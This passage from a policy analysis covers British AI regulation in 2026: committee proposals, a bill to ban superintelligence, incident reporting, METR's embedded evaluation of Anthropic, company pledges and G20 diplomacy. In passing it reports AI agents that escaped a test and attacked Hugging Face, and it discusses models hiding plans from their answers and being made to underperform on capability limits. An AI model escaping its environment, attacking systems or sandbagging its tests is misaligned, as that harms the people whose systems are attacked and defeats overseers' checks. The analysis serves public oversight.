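The lack of a definition of acceptable risk, the first gap without a counterpart, could undermine the third guardrail. An independent expert can measure how good a model is at hacking, but somebody else has to decide what level of ability is unacceptable. At present the companies largely decide this themselves, as Anthropic does with its own thresholds. The committee is right that this responsibility must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. Ministers might find the decisions very uncomfortable, though, because any threshold they set will either stop some useful products or allow some danger that they will later have to defend.

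The committee also suggested that five approaches might be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

It warned that each has limitations on its own and asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

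This programme is too large for ministers to complete quickly. Mandatory incident reporting, access to models and a power to stop would help most during an AI shock. Whistleblower protection might help before one by bringing out employees' warnings sooner, though British law could protect staff in London much more easily than staff in California. Digital rights and liability would matter more afterwards, when people were seeking compensation.

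Burnham and the committee agree that an international convention is needed, and the committee has called for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. They disagree mainly about whether domestic law should wait for it. The government is expected to reply to a select committee within two months, so its response is due in mid-January.

### The September call for an AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both the Commons and the Lords, called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It began its inquiry in July 2025 and held ten evidence sessions. The committee has six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and a crossbench peer.

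The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused more on harm that is already happening than on sudden emergencies. It heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisons using AI to profile inmates in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and employers using AI to flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, argued in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country, including Britain, has an approach to AI that is fit for purpose.

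*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. One would ban AI that infers people's emotions. Another would require due diligence from the companies that develop AI as well as the organisations that use it. The committee objected that large developers can currently pass legal responsibility to their customers, who often have less money and know less about the risks.

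That recommendation would also help in an AI shock. If a hospital's AI system failed because of a fault in the underlying model, the hospital could not repair the model and might not even find the fault. A duty on the developer would fall on the only organisation able to fix the fault. Most of the other proposals would do little to help at the start of an emergency, and a new regulator could take years to set up. A minister who promised "an AI bill" could mean this broad law or a short one about frontier models, and passing one would not necessarily satisfy people who wanted the other.

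### The question about voluntary commitments

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put the issue to Narayan most directly in a letter of 4 September, written after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. She asked whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new statutory requirements, and how confident it was that developers tested their models robustly enough before releasing them.

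Narayan came close to an answer on 12 October, when he told the Commons in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. Less than three weeks earlier, he had told Byrne only that he was keeping every option open, so the government's position was moving.

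The incident team could fill a gap, because victims of escaped agents might not know how to remove them. But unless Parliament gives the team legal powers, it will depend on developers' cooperation, as AISI does.

### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September, six days before his committee reported, Sobel introduced a more drastic proposal of his own in the Commons, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills almost never pass without the government's help, and mostly serve to draw attention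 to an issue.

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of Labour, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also signed. The signatories span an unusually wide political range but make up only about one in twenty MPs and peers.

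The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. By the end of that month Burnham was warning, as the signatories had, that AI could advance beyond human control, but he proposed guardrails rather than a ban.

**Who wants a ban or a pause.** ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published the letter. The Future of Life Institute, whose Mark Brakel called for limits on recursive self-improvement in September, organised a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build such systems safely and there was strong public support for doing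 so. This makes the proposal more like an indefinite pause than a permanent ban, though it could last a very long time if scientists continue to disagree.

**Defining the legal threshold.** A ban on superintelligence would be hard to write into law because AI already outperforms nearly everyone at some tasks and does worse than an ordinary office worker at others. A developer could deny, perhaps sincerely, that its model was superintelligent. If regulators had to prove that a system was superintelligent before acting, they could act only after somebody had built one. A workable law would need to stop developers earlier, for example when a model could do AI research without people. That would also prohibit some systems that would have turned out to be harmless and useful, and supporters of a ban should accept this openly.

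**Whether a British ban would matter.** The usual objection, that a ban would not bind the American and Chinese companies that lead development, is mostly right. OpenAI could carry on in San Francisco, and Britain would have lost influence over the technology without becoming any safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers who are among the strongest supporters of a ban, argue that a superintelligence built anywhere with current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a ban in one country would not protect that country.

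Google DeepMind is an exception to this objection, because it is one of the world's leading AI companies and has its headquarters in London. A British ban on development would apply to its work there. Its American parent could move that work to California, but moving hundreds of researchers would take time, and some might refuse to go.

The signatories asked for "a coalition of the willing" as well as a British law, and a country that had already restricted its own laboratories might find it easier to recruit others. Britain did something similar in 2001, when it banned human reproductive cloning without a worldwide treaty. The United Nations later adopted only a non-binding declaration. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because few people stood to make money from cloning humans, whereas AI companies have spent enormous sums on the race that Sobel wants to stop.

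### Where the parties stand

The question in the title of Politics Home's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (4 December 2026) is still open. Burnham set out the government's position on 30 November. The best guide to the other parties' positions is mostly what their politicians said before then, and his warning may have changed some minds.

Burnham puts international principles before an AI bill. Among Labour MPs, Byrne and Sobel want Parliament to do more at home, and McDonnell backs a ban on superintelligence. Labour's 2024 manifesto is closer to Byrne's position than to Burnham's.

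**Conservatives.** In July, Badenoch warned against overregulation. After the DWP attack, she stressed that humans had carried it out, which suggests that she would rather pursue the attackers than restrict the technology. Not everyone in her party agrees, as Goldsmith showed by signing the September letter.

The Liberal Democrats have been more favourable to international limits. In the January Lords debate *AI Systems*, Clement-Jones (2026) said he had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, which calls on governments to agree on things that AI must never do. He cited an AI-enabled spying campaign that Anthropic had detected in September 2025. Ed Davey, the party's leader, has since challenged Burnham over the report that Anthropic withheld a model from AISI. Both men seem likely to support stronger powers, but neither man's remarks set out a party policy on Sobel's bill.

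Some SNP politicians signed the September letter. Reform UK said in July 2025 that it would repeal the Online Safety Act. Unless Reform made an exception, repeal would also remove the power ministers gained this year to make regulations on AI.

Labour has a large enough majority to pass an AI bill without votes from any of these parties, so the disagreement within government that Breese described is a bigger obstacle than the opposition. Burnham is best placed to settle that disagreement.

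## Getting AI companies to disclose risks and accept checks

Burnham's second guardrail would have AI developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third would let independent experts check how well developers manage those risks. Until Parliament grants new powers, both depend on the companies' consent. Four days after Burnham's speech, Anthropic refused to show MPs much of the evidence behind the most detailed outside check yet of its research.

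### What a developer would report

The European Union has already worked out some of the detail in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a developer that signs must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The developer's report covers the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role, the root cause and what the developer has done in response. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

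These deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cyber-security breach, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the victim 24 hours. If Britain adopted both, a hospital might have to report a break-in by an AI agent four days before the agent's developer did. A short first notice within 24 hours, with the details to follow, would be more useful to the NCSC.

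Burnham could ask for some of this now. A company that has signed the European code could send the same report to the UK government with little extra work. Meta refused to sign the code, so it would need a separate arrangement.

Defining an incident is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed American framework, noted that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Ministers could avoid some of this delay by listing reportable events. The list might include an agent leaving its test environment, an agent entering somebody else's system, and staff trying and failing to stop a model. The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified under the first two.

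Burnham also wants developers to disclose "what they know", and this disclosure would need a trigger other than an accident. The day a company gives most of its employees a new model would be a useful one. Brinsa describes this as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic, because it puts models the company never released on the same timeline as those it did. A developer could give AISI that date and its own test results in confidence without revealing how it built the model.

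Who receives the reports will affect how frank they are. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, partly because NASA cannot fine them or take away their licences. AISI has a similar advantage, since it is not a regulator. If ministers used AISI staff to carry out compulsory inspections, developers might become more guarded about near misses. To avoid this, AISI could receive reports of near misses while a separate regulator receives reports of actual harm.

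### What an expert inside a laboratory could do

Burnham has suggested that experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", and this is already happening at one company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could see test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and question the researchers who had produced them.

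Being able to ask questions matters because a company's internal numbers are easy to misread. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures can differ because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

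The access was limited in that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR had tried unreleased models earlier in the year, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal that a model is planning something it leaves out of its answer.

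The pilot, a shorter look at four companies, also involved few important redactions, so its report was more open than the one from METR's longer stay at a single company. This is probably because the pilot was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside companies, whereas a report on how AI speeds up research could help a competitor speed up its own research.

An on-site expert therefore needs several things Burnham has not mentioned, including the right to test internal models, the right to see records the company would rather withhold, and someone in government to report alarming findings to. Nuclear power offers a precedent. American regulations give the government's resident inspectors the same right of access to a plant as its regular employees, which is close to what Anthropic gave METR. But a power company cannot withdraw that access, and the inspectors work for a regulator that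 can shut the plant down. The regulator also moves them to another site after at most seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

METR has a milder version of this problem, because its most valuable work depends on companies inviting it back. This does not seem to have softened its judgements so far, since it has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. But a government that relied on invited evaluators would struggle to notice if one began to hold back criticism.

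### Too few testers

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. At that rate, ten people could work permanently at the four companies that gave evidence to Byrne's committee in October. This is easily affordable, but they would assess only how much AI speeds up research. Other specialists would have to check for dangerous biology, hacking skills and signs that a model was deceiving its testers.

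Few people can do this work, and AI companies want to hire them too. Burnham has meanwhile given AISI more to do. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it will offer evaluations to companies, publish details of new international standards and share its expertise with other countries. AISI will need more staff to do all of this at once, or it will have to decide which tasks come first.

Private firms could do some of the checking. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. Such a market would train more testers, but a company that chooses and pays its own examiner may prefer a lenient one. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed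 expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's conclusion was partly a judgement on which its team was not unanimous, and nobody without the same access can repeat the exercise.

### The redaction dispute

METR's November report was about Anthropic using AI to speed up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an evaluator, found most informative. Byrne raised the report with Burnham at the Liaison Committee. He correctly said that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the evidence, but slightly misdescribed the evidence as being about how Anthropic was "using AI to keep AI safe".

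The public can't know exactly what is missing. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. But it had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Some of the missing evidence may well concern computing power and training, which Anthropic's October statement gave as examples of commercially sensitive information.

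Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help its competitors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its policy on scaling up models safely, defended them on X for the same reason. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In his transcript, Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would go along with the four principles, and mentioned the redactions only as a reason to doubt it. Burnham replied by talking about his own conversations with the companies, which was a fair response to that question.

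Byrne got a more direct answer on 4 December, when White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give him the unredacted report. White called the difficulty this caused for outsiders "a trade-off" that Anthropic was continuing to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still share it with his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by Friday 11 December.

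Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic argues that competitors would learn from the evidence, and eleven MPs are not competitors. But the company has some reason to worry about what a committee might do with its documents. In 2018, the Commons committee on digital affairs used Parliament's powers to obtain internal Facebook papers from the head of an American software company who was visiting London. A Californian court had sealed the papers, but the committee published about 250 pages of them within weeks.

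If Anthropic refuses again, Byrne could ask it to show the evidence to AISI instead. AISI's staff could understand it more quickly than MPs and could tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions, without disclosing the details. Parliament would still have to trust someone else's assessment, but it would come from people who work for the British state. Burnham could make this request himself, and it would be an easy way to test whether the companies will act on their stated support for transparency.

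### What the companies offered that week

White's letter was friendly except about the missing evidence. She said METR's findings were serious, that MPs were right to examine them, and that Anthropic valued its partnership with the British government. She also pointed to an essay Dario Amodei had published on 30 November, the day of Burnham's speech. OpenAI's leaders made proposals the same day. The companies had presumably prepared the essay and proposals before they knew what Burnham would say, so these are better evidence of what the companies were willing to do than of how they reacted to him.

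In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. According to White, Amodei also set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

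The delay is a real setback for Anthropic, but its effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a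 lower score is better. (Strictly, models predict fragments of words, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment.)

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A developer at the limit could use it to make a model far better at hacking while barely changing the model's perplexity.

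Companies normally want high test scores, so evaluators know to look for exaggeration. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look weaker than it was, and could train it to predict the test text badly. Evaluators may be less prepared for this kind of gaming, but they could make it harder by keeping the text secret and changing it often.

Computing power, the usual alternative, also has problems as a threshold. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A British law with the same threshold could miss most models from Anthropic, one of the companies that most worry ministers.

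### What Britain could verify or enforce

| Proposal | Evidence needed to check it | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining until January | Records of the jobs running on its computers | Depends on Anthropic or an evaluator on site |
| Anthropic holds back new frontier models from general release | Whether customers can use a new model | Anyone can check |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Logs of how its staff use the model | Depends on Anthropic or an evaluator on site |
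| OpenAI's limits on ability | Scores on secret text, plus tests of practical skills | AISI could run the tests if it had access to internal models |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | An agreed measure of speed, and internal data like METR's | No agreed measure yet |

Burnham could not enforce any of these promises today. The pause on releases is the only one he could verify from public information, and the one customers would notice Anthropic breaking. He could not tell from electricity use whether the company had kept its promise on pretraining, because its computers can use just as much power for other research.

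The voluntary promises are still useful to Burnham. Amodei has stated a number of days and a month, so an evaluator at Anthropic could report in January whether the company has kept to them. Burnham could ask Amodei to let METR or AISI do this and publish a one-line answer, which would reveal no trade secrets. He could also ask Google DeepMind to make similar promises. OpenAI's limits would take much longer, because companies would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

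### Testing before release

The chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has also asked for testing before release. Hostile states and criminals can use a new model on the day it comes out, so testing it earlier gives the NCSC time to warn people whose systems it could break into. AISI can do this only if developers consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. About five weeks later, the company announced much deeper access for METR, so it is evidently willing to let outsiders examine its work, but it chooses which outsiders.

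Testing before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Such testing also comes too late for a model that a company has already used internally for months. MI6's request would therefore do much more to prevent misuse by outsiders than a loss of control inside a laboratory. To help prevent a loss of control, AISI would need access when employees first start using a model widely.

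### The King's principles

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the King had been "convening work" on AI too. He said a session at the palace would follow up earlier discussions at Ditchley Park, an Oxfordshire country house that hosts policy conferences. The King's initiative has ten principles of its own.

A constitutional monarch cannot compel companies to act, but executives who might send a deputy to a minister's meeting will usually come to the palace in person. They may also speak more freely to a host who will never regulate them. The drawback is that the King's ten principles add to Burnham's four and Amodei's five. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could endorse all of these and still decide for itself what to redact. Burnham would learn more by asking each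 company to accept one specific duty, such as telling AISI within a day of an agent escaping from a test.

### Lobbying

Some people worry that the companies already have too much influence over the ministers who are supposed to check them. The anti-corruption group Transparency International UK counted almost 500 AI lobbying meetings in 2025, compared with 42 in 2022. The 2022 figure was unusually low because ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November that year, and few ministers had much reason to discuss AI before then. The count also doesn't record who persuaded whom.

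A more specific concern is Matt Clifford's reported move to a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, the research funder. In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah asked what would stop Anthropic from benefiting from commercially valuable information that ARIA holds. She also asked whether a conflict of interest could ever be too serious to manage through recusal, which means stepping out of particular decisions. Recusal works when the affected decisions are few and easy to identify. It is difficult at ARIA because much of the research it funds involves AI.

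Britain's lobbying register would reveal little about this kind of work, because it covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own employees. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every few months, usually with only a few words on what each meeting was about.

The best reply to these worries is that ministers have to talk to the companies, because the companies know things that nobody else does. AISI grew out of a conversation between Rishi Sunak and three chief executives, and Burnham's calls to Amodei and Hassabis helped prompt his warning. A prime minister who refused such calls to avoid being lobbied would be less prepared.

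But this reply is weaker while the companies also withhold evidence. Anthropic's chief executive can tell Burnham privately how fast the company's research is moving, but MPs cannot see the data needed to check what he says. Downing Street did at least disclose the calls and what Burnham had asked. It could also have an AISI researcher join such calls and ask afterwards for the evidence behind any important claims the executives made.

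## Reaching an international agreement in time

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami meeting on 14 and 15 December. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree the Manchester Compact when he hosts them in November 2027. He needs the support of the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, but President Trump has already told the United Nations that his government rejects international control of AI.

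### What the presidency lets Britain do

The G20 has no charter, headquarters or permanent staff. One member runs it each year, choosing the priorities, chairing the meetings, inviting guest countries and writing the first draft of the statement the leaders will sign. Writing the draft is an advantage because other governments have to argue to remove a sentence, and on minor points many won't bother.

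But Burnham cannot use the G20 to bind anyone. It works by consensus, so any member can block wording, and its declarations have no legal force. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) pointed out that the wording still matters because governments cite it when they act at home. The G20 adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019, and the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge traced how later presidencies repeated and extended them. G20 wording can therefore last for years, but there is no obvious example of a company building an AI model differently because of it.

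Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009, Britain's most recent, is a more encouraging precedent. Burnham hopes to follow Brown's model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis. Brown hosted the leaders in London in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. The Board cannot force a country to do anything either, but regulators around the world have adopted much of what it recommends.

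The G20 can therefore act in well under a year, and its voluntary standards can change behaviour. But Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because every leader at the table had an economy in trouble and Washington wanted a deal. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on governing AI might also become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, a good draft would be worth having even if it failed in Manchester, because leaders could return to it after an AI shock.

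### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

Burnham floated the idea to reporters on the eve of the UN General Assembly in September. He said Britain was "uniquely positioned" to lead on AI because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and that AISI's expertise could help it act as an "honest broker". He also said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would reassure Trump that Britain's approach was measured (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

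In his speech on 22 September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He wanted these to give governments more transparency and access, and to make development safe.

The speech also showed how hard it would be for Britain to look neutral. Burnham called Britain "America's closest ally" and announced an AI defence partnership with Washington to protect critical national infrastructure. *Rise to this moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no further detail about the partnership. China knew about the alliance long before September, and it has signed British-drafted declarations on AI before. But its negotiators could reasonably ask whether Britain, as broker, would seek American approval for a draft before showing it to them.

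Burnham also declined to join an initiative on global AI rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. He said his G20 plan would bring such efforts together. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and thought Burnham should have signed. Jones suggested the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because AISI has special access to American models. Burnham might have lost some goodwill by signing on the day of his first meeting with Trump. But staying out gave the governments that most want international rules a reason to doubt how hard he would push for them.

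By 30 November the plan had a name, four guardrails and a date. It still had no text.

### The steps to Manchester

The first step is AISI's. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, which is about a week away. The choice of what to standardise will affect how the US government reacts. In a joint statement from their September meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, G20 ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI" (G20, 2026). A common method for measuring how much of a company's research is led by AI would fit that wording, but a rule about when a company must stop would not. Starting with measurement seems sensible, because governments could not enforce a limit until they agreed how to measure it.

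American officials will still control the text in Miami. Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to build new institutions for governing AI. If the leaders endorse that position, Burnham will begin his G20 presidency with Britain having just signed an agreement that makes his own plan harder. He would probably do better to ask for one neutral sentence saying that officials will discuss AISI's draft than to fight for all four guardrails at a summit Trump is hosting.

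The negotiation would then take up most of 2027. Each leader has a personal representative, known as a sherpa. The sherpas meet several times a year, while ministers meet separately on particular subjects. Officials circulate drafts with the disputed words in square brackets and try to settle them before the summit. Burnham could invite Norway as a guest, since its government has already done some of the work.

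The leaders usually settle only what their officials could not. If Trump still objected in Manchester, Burnham could weaken the text until everyone accepted it, or let the other members go further without the United States. The G20 has done the latter before. At Hamburg in 2017, the leaders noted the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other members reaffirmed their commitment to it. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how, in Johannesburg in November 2025, members adopted a declaration that covered AI, without the United States. A compact made this way could have stronger wording, but the country where most of the companies affected were based would not have agreed to it.

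Burnham acknowledged to MPs that the world could not wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) interpreted this to mean that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then. Downing Street's statement sets no G20 deadline between Miami and November.

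Ministers could agree on some parts of a compact in the spring without waiting for leaders, including a list of emergency contacts and a common form for reporting an escaped AI agent. Britain, the United States, the EU, Canada and Japan already belong to a network of government bodies that test AI, launched in San Francisco in 2024. Its members could try out the form first. China is not a member, so somebody would have to approach Beijing separately.

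### Twelve months against six

The negotiation would last about twelve months, from Burnham's speech to the summit. AI-led research at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half that time, between February and August 2026.

Any estimate of the share when the leaders meet depends almost entirely on the assumption used. The table takes the February figure as 1 per cent, and its results are illustrations, not forecasts.

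| Assumption | February 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share stalls at its August 2026 level | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| It gains 25 percentage points every six months | 51% | 76% | 89% |
| The odds that AI leads a piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last row describes an S-shaped curve, which is how many new technologies spread. The ratio of Anthropic's research led by AI to the rest rose about 35-fold in six months, from 1:99 to 26:74. If it rose that much again in the next six months, AI would lead nearly all of the company's research before the sherpas had got far into their work.

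The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that diplomacy is moving more slowly than the technology. One company's figure for who directs its research is weak evidence about the technology as a whole, and the share could stop rising. A summit date is also a poor measure of how fast governments can move, because negotiators often settle most of a text in the last few weeks and frightened leaders can bring the date forward.

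It also depends on what the agreement contains. A commitment that people must be able to intervene would mean the same in November 2027 as it does now, though it might be much harder to keep. A numerical limit based on today's models could be obsolete before anyone signed it. The mismatch could also be worse than the comparison implies, because countries would still have to pass laws or set up checks after the summit. The Straits Times noted that the NCSC wants Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and such an attack could easily come before those measures were in place.

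### What other governments have said

In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he said his government would now call "super intelligence". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, adding that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. Some American executives, however, also wanted oversight, and Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for it, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

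The Chapel Hill agreement is a better guide to what American officials will accept, because they helped to write it. The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". It favours existing regulators over new ones and voluntary cooperation between countries, and says governments should consider what they lose by delaying a technology. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that every member backed the principles, including China, Russia and, awkwardly for Burnham, Britain.

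The same document says governments should focus new regulation on "novel considerations" that existing laws cannot adequately address. Recursive self-improvement fits that description, because no country has a body of law that deals with it. British negotiators could therefore present the Compact as an application of the Carolina Principles. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, would probably resist, since he said in September that governments should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem". But he would find it harder to reject a proposal that used his own government's wording.

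China's stated position is closer to Burnham's than America's is. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. So Beijing might readily sign the first guardrail, but allowing independent experts inside Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger request. TechRepublic interpreted China's support for the Carolina Principles as tactical, because both superpowers benefit from light outside controls while they compete. The rivalry is also getting worse, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests.

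The European Union would have to concede the least, because its AI Act already imposes duties like those in the guardrails. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said at Chapel Hill that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries", and pointed to the weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed. The EU may worry that a weak agreement would be worse than none. The Next Web argued that a G20 consensus against international oversight would make European enforcement look like an outlier. Canada, another member, signalled before the meeting that it wanted to balance innovation and public safety.

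At the G7 summit in France in June, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called instead for an American-led coalition to set AI standards. A source told CNBC that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted it to exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that the G7 should accept the offer if governments and civil society helped set the standards. A smaller group of allies could agree faster and share more secrets, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model built in China, and it might persuade Beijing that safety standards were meant to hold China back.

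Analysts who responded to Burnham's speech of 30 November mostly focused on the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) said that Britain could lead through the G20 but needed both countries' support. Enikos, drawing on Politico, called the diplomacy a minefield and said that Burnham also faced disagreements inside his own government.

### What the Bletchley summit achieved

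Britain tried this in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), by the British foreign policy think tank BFPG, describes the inclusion of everyone who mattered as the summit's great success. Sunak had invited China despite reported objections from other countries and MPs.

| What the summit secured | What became of it |
|---|---|
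| A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | It created no duties. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 |
| A British institute to test frontier AI | AISI survived two changes of prime minister and a change of name |
| A plan for governments to test leading companies' models before release, without China | Companies have allowed some tests, but they still decide which |
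| An international scientific report on AI safety | More than 100 experts wrote it, and new editions have followed |

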